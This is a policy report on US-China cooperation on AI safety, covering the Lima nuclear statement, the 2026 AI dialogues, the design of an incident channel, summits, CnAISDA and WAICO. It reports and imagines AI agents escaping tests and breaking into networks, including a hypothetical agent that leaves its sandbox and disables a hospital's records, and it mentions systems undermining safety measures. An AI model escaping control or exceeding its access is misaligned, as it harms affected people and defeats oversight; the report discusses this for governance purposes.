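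The crisis does suggest that fear can make rivals cooperate. But the hotline limited no weapons and required little trust, and each side benefited if the other could quickly explain an accident. An AI hotline would have the same advantages. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Washington and Beijing agreed to their AI dialogue in September 2026. They did so without anything as frightening as the Cuban crisis and without the larger American lead that McGuire recommends. They have not shown that they can agree on limits to their own AI, which is the harder test he has in mind.

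### What Britain and other countries could add

Britain invited China to the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, despite political opposition. Singer thinks the decision was correct, because both countries want to prevent terrorists from building biological weapons and powerful AI systems from deceiving their developers. He argued in 2024 that Britain could act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. He proposed, among other things, that the two countries prepare for AI emergencies together and fund independent research on how to check developers' safety tests.

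Britain has some advantages as a partner. UK AISI has tested Chinese models and has useful experience to share. Britain also can't lift American chip controls, so Chinese diplomats have less reason to spend meetings objecting to them. And if the American and Chinese governments stopped talking, British and Chinese experts could continue. But Britain has no authority over the leading American or Chinese developers. It would also have to protect what American companies tell it in confidence, or they might stop cooperating with UK AISI.

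Countries that use Chinese models can influence suppliers as customers. For example, an Indonesian ministry could refuse to buy a model until the supplier published tests of how easily attackers can hijack it. If several governments asked for the same tests, Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to run them, regardless of relations between the US and China. A small country may lack the staff to check the results, but it could rely on a shared testing centre or another government's institute.

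### Does engagement help the party control people?

A foreign minister who praises China's AI regulation also lends some respectability to the system that censors chatbots. Chinese leaders value this kind of recognition and, according to Singer, repeatedly praise the Bletchley summit. Technical help could do more direct harm if officials used it for censorship or surveillance.

Governments are less likely to appear to endorse China's political controls if they are specific about what they support. A joint statement on testing models for help with biological weapons doesn't endorse China's rules on political speech, whereas general praise for "Chinese AI governance" might. Sheehan wants American officials to learn from how China registers and tests models but not to copy its controls on expression. Diplomats can also criticise abuses while discussing shared risks, as the Americans did in Geneva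 in 2024 when they raised China's misuse of AI.

The risk of giving China technical help on AI safety depends on the kind of help. Chinese companies already know how to make a model avoid discussing Tiananmen, so a foreign test for dangerous biological knowledge would add little to their ability to censor. Methods for monitoring users carry more risk, because software that identifies people asking how to grow a pathogen could also identify people asking how to organise a protest. Foreign governments have good reason not to help China improve that software.

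## What have the American and Chinese governments agreed on AI?

The American and Chinese governments agreed in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, they agreed that officials should meet to discuss AI and that each country should warn the other of serious AI incidents. Both governments have announced these agreements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two presidents have since agreed to keep people involved in other military decisions too, but the Chinese account of their meeting doesn't mention this. None of these agreements limits what either country may build.

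### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a team of technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. But Geopolitechs reports that the science ministry, the industry ministry, the national planning agency and the CAC also took part in supporting roles, so the main regulators of Chinese models were present.

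According to Geopolitechs, Washington treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing the risks of AI, while Beijing also saw it as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks once had. That would explain why China sent diplomats and why, as McGuire complains, they spent their time on chip controls.

After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never said this before. The White House also said the leaders wanted their countries to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, which commits them to very little.

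It is unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed to the nuclear statement. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the talks with producing the statement, but Asia Financial reported that they apparently hadn't covered nuclear decisions. Washington had also spent months pressing Beijing to discuss nuclear arms, and that pressure may have contributed more than the talks did.

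The Lima statement has firmer support than any later agreement on military AI because both governments put it in writing. It requires a person to control the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but it does not cover the software that warns this person of an attack. A false warning could persuade a president to launch, even though a person would still make the decision. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would prefer the two countries to agree on red lines and detailed controls, and then bring in Britain, France and Russia.

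The two governments did not build on the statement. AI Safety in China found that they held no formal talks on AI risks between their Geneva talks and the spring of 2026.

### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI.

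The Americans showed interest in the subject despite the omission. Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the visit. Trump told reporters on his plane that he had discussed AI guardrails with Xi, though The Next Web considered this more a procedural signal than a policy announcement.

Bessent said that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had said before the visit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". These aims are compatible, but the two sides disagreed more about who should write the rules. During the visit, Bessent said that the United States would apply its own best practices and values to AI and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most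 Powerful Models*. He doubted that the talks would happen if China were ahead. That week, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks the United States defined alone. Cai doesn't speak for the government, but Chinese officials have also objected to foreign tests of Chinese models. The agreements that followed set no standards, which avoided the dispute.

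Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. By then trade negotiators had taken over from the diplomats and security officials involved in 2024. Scholars at Fudan University thought the change was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a stable way of working. They also expected the AI talks to focus more on trade and export controls.

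### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 20 September, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. Greer said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the discussion, so the Fudan scholars' expectation had not yet come true.

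The Chinese side was slow to respond in public. Li said the talks had been "not bad". The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described them as candid and constructive. Stanciuc notes that the account didn't address Bessent's proposal. On 24 September the commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their "first dialogue on AI" as part of the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

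Xi was in Washington by then, and the proposal became an agreement within five days. Late on 25 September, the White House said in a fact sheet that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the text. The Chinese statement the next day also included the channel. The agreement may have come quickly partly because Chinese scholars had already suggested something similar. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had called for ways to communicate about AI incidents, warning that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack.

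China's foreign ministry also said the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The memorandum could help if a faulty military system caused an incident at sea, though it isn't specifically about AI.

The leaders' remarks differed more than the documents did. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Afterwards, Trump ruled out slowing down. He said the United States was leading by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China.

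### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described more ambitious plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the American government's hope, and it is hard to reconcile with Trump's refusal to open up unless American officials share methods for testing models but not for building them.

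Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese readout also promised more cooperation on AI. The White House had not published its own readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly afterwards.

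The claim about military decisions comes from an interview that Bessent gave to the American channel CNBC on 20 November. He described the agreement in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) contains the first and second versions, and a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times contains the last. The versions would permit different things. If a commander orders an attack and 50 drones then choose their own targets, the attack satisfies the last version because a person was involved in launching it. It would probably break the first, because the drones made 50 military decisions on their own.

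Even the strictest version requires less than the Lima statement did, because a person "involved" in a decision might only have been told about it, while a person who controls it can refuse. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The agreement may still prove valuable if officials write it down, but for now it is Bessent's summary of a conversation.

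On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had also agreed to "do some joint guardrails" because super intelligence might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The day before, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) had used the more definite phrase "minimum guardrails", but it cites no document, so the phrase should count as unconfirmed.

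Trump's promise surprised people because he had spent the autumn opposing limits. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he rejected global regulation of AI on the same day he met Xi. He may see no contradiction, since two governments can set guardrails for themselves without accepting rules from an international body. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he had told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations.

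Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, and the three declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They could have extended the Lima statement to Russia at the meeting, as Sun had proposed, but KJZZ reports only that they agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

### Where the two accounts differ

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
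|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI (May) | Not in the fact sheet, but Bessent called it a major achievement | The leaders agreed to launch it |
| Its name (September) | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Its meetings (September) | The "next exchange" would take place by November | The first session had taken place, and the next was due before the end of November |
| Warnings (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |
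| Military decisions (November) | People must be involved, according to Bessent | Xi said AI must stay under human control, with no mention of military decisions |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump promised "joint guardrails" | More cooperation on AI |

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Yet on 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson still referred to the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The difference is probably harmless, because Trump uses the term for all AI. But "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, and an agent could damage a foreign network without being that capable. The officials who set up the channel should therefore define an incident by what happened, not by how intelligent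 the system was.

The omission of military decisions matters more. Both governments published the nuclear statement in 2024, so it would be embarrassing for either to deny it later. Xi's sentence about human control in November 2026 could cover weapons, but it could equally refer to chatbots. In these accounts, Beijing hasn't contradicted Bessent, but it hasn't agreed with him either.

### Has the dialogue met?

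Officials have met at least once to discuss AI under the new arrangement. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, Bessent and He Lifeng would lead the dialogue and its first session took place during the trade consultations of 20 to 23 September. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had described the planned meeting as the first official US-China talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office. Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* calls the November talks "inaugural", but the White House calls them the "next exchange", which fits the Chinese account better.

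It is less certain that the second session took place by the end of November. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent was there. The accounts of their meeting don't show whether officials also held a separate session, where they could have discussed testing methods or the details of the channel.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade and chips are likely to take up much of their time, because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and Beijing wants to prevent further export controls. The leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. On AI, the most useful results would be modest: a written version of what Bessent said about military decisions, some content for the joint guardrails, and the names of the offices that will run the incident channel.

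Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks gives AI a regular place on the agenda, but the AI talks could stop if the truce collapsed. The incident channel should therefore be able to work without the trade negotiators.

### How the incident channel would have to work

Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel, but officials in both capitals still need procedures for using it in an emergency. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. The Asia Society warned that the leaders would end up with "a channel rather than a process" without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up.

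Companies would have to report AI incidents to their own governments before the two governments could share them. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would need systems requiring major AI companies to report incidents. Neither country has a complete system. China's rules don't make clear whether companies must report escapes that do no damage. The US federal government imposes no general duty to report, and the laws in California and New York send reports to state officials, who don't run the channel between the two governments.

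Next, the two governments would need to decide when to notify each other. Triolo suggests doing so when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce more notices and more false alarms than Chan's, but with less risk of a warning coming too late to help. The governments could combine the two by sending a short notice when an agent gets into a foreign system and an urgent one if it causes serious harm.

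They would also have to decide whether to report deliberate attacks, which Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. Both governments could gain from warning each other about criminals, but neither will announce an operation by its own spies, so the channel can't cover everything an AI system does to a foreign network.

Someone would then have to receive and understand the message. Triolo expects each country to need dedicated technical staff, in existing safety institutes or in new bodies. CAISI could provide American staff who know how models behave. CnAISDA is its natural Chinese counterpart, but it is a network of institutes and can't order a company to explain itself, so the CAC or the national computer emergency centre would probably have to take part. Regular test messages would show whether anyone answers.

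Both sides would also want to protect secrets, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how well they do so. A useful warning can be short, giving the time of the escape, the internet addresses the agent uses, the systems it has reached and a way to block the agent. The receiving country doesn't need the model's weights or an account of how the company trained it. Companies and officials would report more readily if both governments promised not to treat a warning as an admission of guilt.

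Technical staff and the officials above them could handle most incidents. Sisson says that both leaders should quickly hear of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure. The two governments would have to list these systems in advance, because a junior official may hesitate to alert a president to what might be only a broken server.

### An imagined accident

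Suppose a company in Hangzhou is testing AI agents over a weekend on rented servers in Malaysia. On Saturday evening, one agent finds an open internet connection and leaves the test. An engineer notices and tells her manager. The agent hasn't damaged anything yet, so no Chinese rule clearly requires a report, and the process fails at the first step because the manager decides to wait until Monday.

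During the night the agent breaks into an Ohio hospital's network, and nurses can no longer open patients' records. American investigators trace the attack to the Malaysian servers and learn that a Chinese company is renting them. Without a channel between the two governments, they might conclude that Chinese intelligence is attacking American hospitals.

With a contact on each side, the American contact can ask whether the incident is a test that has gone wrong. The Chinese contact then calls the company, which admits the problem and shuts down its agents. Being able to ask is as important as the duty to warn, because the developer may be hiding an accident or not know it has had one.

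The Chinese contact then sends the addresses the agent used and the accounts it created, so that the hospital can remove the agent. The hardest detail to share may be the software flaw that let the agent in. The hospital needs to know about the flaw to repair it, but intelligence services in either country might want to keep it for themselves. If the two governments haven't agreed beforehand on whether to share such flaws, the hospital could wait for days while officials argue.

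The Americans can check part of the explanation by watching whether the attack stops when the company says it has switched off the agents. If it does stop, that would show that the company controlled them, but not that the escape was accidental, because a spy agency could also stop an attack and apologise. Records of the test from before the break-in would be better evidence. The company might agree to show them if it could leave out how it built the model.

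The contacts report to He Lifeng and Bessent, who can decide whether to tell the presidents. If the agent had entered a nuclear command system instead of a hospital, the presidents would need to hear about it within minutes, before anyone had a full explanation.

The first real message could easily concern an American AI agent. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI needed a week to identify the agents as its own, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. If the July victim had been a hospital in Chengdu, the American contact could not have told Beijing on the first day whose agents were responsible. A reply that Washington was checking with American laboratories would still have given Chinese officials a reason to wait before blaming the American government.

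## What have international bodies and scientific exchanges achieved with China?

International meetings have drawn Chinese officials, scientists and companies into discussions of extreme AI risks, and some Chinese institutions now use ideas from those discussions. The meetings appear to have had little effect on the models that Chinese companies release. Readers can judge each forum by whether China took part, what the forum produced, and whether anyone behaved differently afterwards.

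### The AI summits

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, China joined the United States, Britain, the European Union and 25 other countries in warning that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding. Britain and the United States also used the summit to announce the first national AI safety institutes, and Singer and colleagues found that this led several leading Chinese experts to want one for China.

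At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu signed a promise to publish a safety framework. 01.AI and MiniMax signed the same promise during the Paris summit in February 2025. None of the three has kept it yet.

China set up its counterpart to the AI safety institutes just as the summits that had inspired it were turning to other subjects. By the time of the Paris summit, the hosts and the Americans were losing interest in safety. Vice President Vance said there that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The month before, France and India had announced national institutes without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. In the Fudan University report *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Yao (2026) argues that the Paris summit and the 2026 summit in India both moved away from safety towards development, innovation and investment.

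### The United Nations

Beijing prefers to discuss AI at the United Nations, where every country has a seat. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two nonbinding resolutions on AI, both without a vote. The United States sponsored one on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China sponsored the other, on helping countries build their AI capacity.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegates discussed the panel's preliminary findings at the first dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Graylin and colleagues describe it as the first meeting of all UN members devoted to AI governance. There were more than 1,500 submissions. Most of those from non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity building, such as training and affordable compute.

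That difference helps explain why the UN has produced little on extreme risks. A government whose universities can't afford AI chips has more urgent concerns than whether a frontier model might deceive its testers. The panel could still help such countries by giving them an independent assessment of dangers they lack the staff to study. But neither the panel nor the dialogue can make a company test a model, and there is no sign yet that either has changed what Chinese developers do.

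### What scientists have agreed

Chinese scientists have had a larger role in the scientific reports than Chinese officials have in the summits' results. After Bletchley, Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular summary of the evidence. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it. The 2026 edition drew attention to Chinese safety documents. Chinese participation makes it harder for officials in Beijing to dismiss the findings as an American view, though it doesn't oblige them to act.

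The Singapore Consensus sets out which safety research is most urgent. Scientists, companies and government institutes met in Singapore to discuss this in April 2025 and again in May 2026. The second edition, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Ant Group and CAICT, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Four Chinese scientists served on the steering committee, including Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

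The 2025 edition covered three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition added a fourth, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because incidents were increasing despite efforts to prevent them. It also called for more work on open-weight models and on AI systems that undermine human oversight. But it acknowledged that research alone is not enough, since existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and developers need stronger incentives to use them.

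The influence of a companion report on AI agents is hard to trace. The report recommends, among other things, giving each agent a traceable identity and only the permissions it needs, and keeping people in charge. Two months later, TC260 asked for much the same in version 3.0 of its framework. CAICT staff had contributed to the Singapore work, so TC260 could have got the ideas through them. But the Singapore group had itself reviewed Chinese rules on agents, and security engineers have limited users' permissions for decades. The similarity shows that the two documents agree, but it is weak evidence that either side influenced the other.

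The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are smaller Track 2 meetings of senior scientists and policy experts. The conveners include Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, ended with a statement that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), earlier IDAIS statements had mostly described such risks as future ones. The signatories included Bengio, Yao, researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

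Some ideas at these meetings have also come from China. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper, drafted mainly by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, that described AI safety as a global public good. That September the IDAIS participants issued a *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

China also hosts its own exchanges. Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a World Internet Conference report that Yi Zeng co-led. It calls for a global system centred on the UN. But a company can contribute to such a report without changing its practices. MiniMax contributed to this one while its promise from the Seoul process remained unfulfilled.

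Some Track 2 meetings deal with narrower problems. In July 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua institutes and two Oxford groups held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Fourteen months later, Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, two months before the American government proposed the channel, is a more obvious cause than the workshop. But the workshop may have helped experts on both sides think through the problem, and one of its Tsinghua hosts has long held talks on AI and security with American think tanks.

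### How China got its own safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the clearest institutional result of these contacts. Chinese scientists had worried about extreme AI risks since the late 2010s, but the idea of a national institute gained momentum only after the Bletchley summit. When the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it at a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed it. The following month, Communist Party leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some experts took as encouragement.

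Several groups then competed to become China's AI safety institute. Organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some websites for self-described Chinese safety institutes went up before the government had endorsed one. Eventually, existing institutions shared the role through a network, CnAISDA, so the government didn't have to choose between them. CnAISDA made its debut at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025.

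Its members include:

- Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number CnAISDA uses
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry

The last of these has done little on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or advocate for the industry's growth. The association's name also combines safety and development, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese.

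In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. UK AISI, by comparison, had more than 100 staff and a budget of about £50 million a year. Some of CnAISDA's members test models, but the association doesn't, and it has no known power to demand a model from a company or delay a release. Its official standing became a little clearer in July 2025, when Huo Fupeng, an official of the national planning agency, said that its founders had set it up "with the support of the government".

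CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, but it has no obvious forum for doing so. The United States launched an international network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024, and China wasn't among the founding members. CnAISDA can still work with individual institutes. UK AISI has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy on attacking models to find their weaknesses. Cooperation with American institutes is harder, partly because the US government restricts exports to the Beijing Academy.

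In Paris, the association's founders made the somewhat ambitious proposal that countries should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", which is hard to do once a developer has published the weights. Yet in a newspaper article introducing CnAISDA, Fu Ying defended open models, arguing that outsiders can find their flaws more easily. The founders have not explained how they reconcile the two positions.

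### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has put more diplomatic effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories. Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela also signed, but no member of the G7 or the European Union did.

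Seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University. The total later reached 38. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, the Beijing Daily reported, and Beijing says China was the first member to do so. It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. The Russian site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date it took effect, but this may be only the date of Russia's own decree.

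In October, China also invited the European Commission to join Waico, according to a Brussels report relayed by Zerkalo.az. In November, its ambassador in Washington invited the United States (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). Neither appears to have accepted.

Official summaries of WAICO's agreement mention safety only in general terms. According to Xinhua, the members want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair". The Russian summary adds that it should be ethical and trustworthy. The members' practical plans include sharing technology, coordinating national strategies and using AI in industry and medicine. The summaries don't mention tests for dangerous capabilities or any duty to report incidents.

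China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published at the World AI Conference in July 2025, is more specific. It predates WAICO and contains 13 proposals, including:

- shared platforms for safety tests whose results other countries would recognise
- a global system for exchanging information about threats
- emergency procedures for AI
- safety guidelines for open-source developers

These measures would be useful, especially for countries that lack the staff to design their own tests. But Concordia AI noted that nobody had named an agency to carry out the plan. The 2026 conference added two more plans, on development and on ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). WAICO could put the safety proposals into practice, but it hasn't announced that it will.

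The organisation has barely started work. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a "first summit" in Beijing, at which Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. Iran's speakers were officials from its foreign ministry and science office, so the event may have been a working meeting rather than a gathering of leaders.

### A public good or an instrument of influence?

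Chinese scholars present WAICO as a way to share the benefits of AI more fairly. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) says WAICO gives developing countries a stronger voice, and Yao describes Chinese open models and training as international public goods. Xi Jinping has promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. If all the places went to WAICO's other 37 members, each country would get about 27 a year, which could matter in a small ministry but wouldn't transform a large country.

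Critics see WAICO as an attempt to set standards and make members dependent on Chinese technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that WAICO doesn't need formal authority to shape how countries use AI. An engineer who learns to build on Alibaba's models will probably recommend them in their home country.

Graylin agrees with the critics about China's intentions but thinks WAICO's programme closely matches what the UN wants to do for poorer countries, so he recommends that outsiders seek observer status and take part in its technical work. Both views can be true, because China can gain influence by providing something useful. The content of WAICO's training would be better evidence of its purpose than the speeches. Teaching officials to test any supplier's model, including a Chinese one, would make members safer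 and less dependent, while teaching them only to install Chinese models would mostly be export promotion.

### How red lines reached a Chinese laboratory

The idea of red lines, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory adopted in its framework, came up at several meetings and in several documents:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | An IDAIS meeting in Beijing proposed red lines on self-replication, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception |
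| May 2024 | Companies in Seoul promised to set thresholds for dangerous risks |
| July 2024 | Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed yellow and red lines for AI |
| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA's founders called for scientific agreement on red lines and early-warning thresholds |
| July 2025 | The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines, and the laboratory tested 18 models against it |

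The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) sets out companies' commitments on safety teams, testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and research. It leaves out the most demanding part of the idea, which is requiring a company to decide in advance which result would stop a release. In July 2025 the alliance added a promise to take part in international discussions, and five more companies signed. It also published 43 examples of how companies carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them too general to show what any one company does.

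The Shanghai AI Laboratory kept and used the thresholds, so its conduct did change. There is fairly good evidence that international contact helped. The framework's list of dangers overlaps heavily with the one from Beijing, including self-replication, deception and cyberattacks. The same people were also involved in both. Brian Tse of Concordia AI and researchers from the laboratory took part in the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai that month. After dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues conclude that Chinese experts adapted international ideas about safety to conditions at home.

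The laboratory might have done the same work without the meetings. Anthropic had published a policy with capability thresholds in 2023, which Chinese researchers could read without meeting anyone. In 2021, the science ministry's advisers had already called for AI to stay under human control. Chinese officials have also long drawn red lines in other areas, such as the minimum area of farmland. Contact probably made the laboratory's work happen sooner and look more like Western frameworks, which makes the results easier to compare.

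The evidence is weaker for companies. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and later delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, but it didn't publish a threshold that the model had crossed. Red lines now have the best chance of reaching other developers through TC260, where Zhou Bowen leads the working group on AI safety. If the group wrote red lines into a mandatory standard, companies that have never attended an international meeting would have to test for them.

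## What obstructs cooperation with China on AI safety?

The United States and China both want the best AI, and each suspects the other of using "safety" as cover for getting ahead. Changing the rules would not end that rivalry, but many of the disputes that hold up safety work are narrower, and governments could settle some of them without giving up an advantage. The loudest dispute, over chips, has so far damaged the talks less than the rhetoric on both sides suggests.

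### How each government blames the other

Beijing says Washington treats ordinary business as a security threat to hold China back. When the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies in October 2026 to stop using Chinese AI, China's commerce ministry accused it of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In the same statement, the ministry told Washington to withdraw the restrictions and make good use of the AI dialogue. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also faults the American approach, arguing that it could cause a conflict and undo progress towards a global safety framework.

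American officials accuse China of taking technology it can't build itself. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House science office accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the visit that it would be "dumb" to sell America's best technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. American officials also accuse Chinese state hackers of hiding in the networks that run US power and water systems.

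Each side leaves out its own part in the problem. China's commerce ministry didn't mention hacking, and American officials rarely acknowledge that denying China the best chips gives it reason to doubt their interest in its safety.

### Chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. On 16 November, BIS announced a rule restricting remote access, which the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls a significant change of policy.

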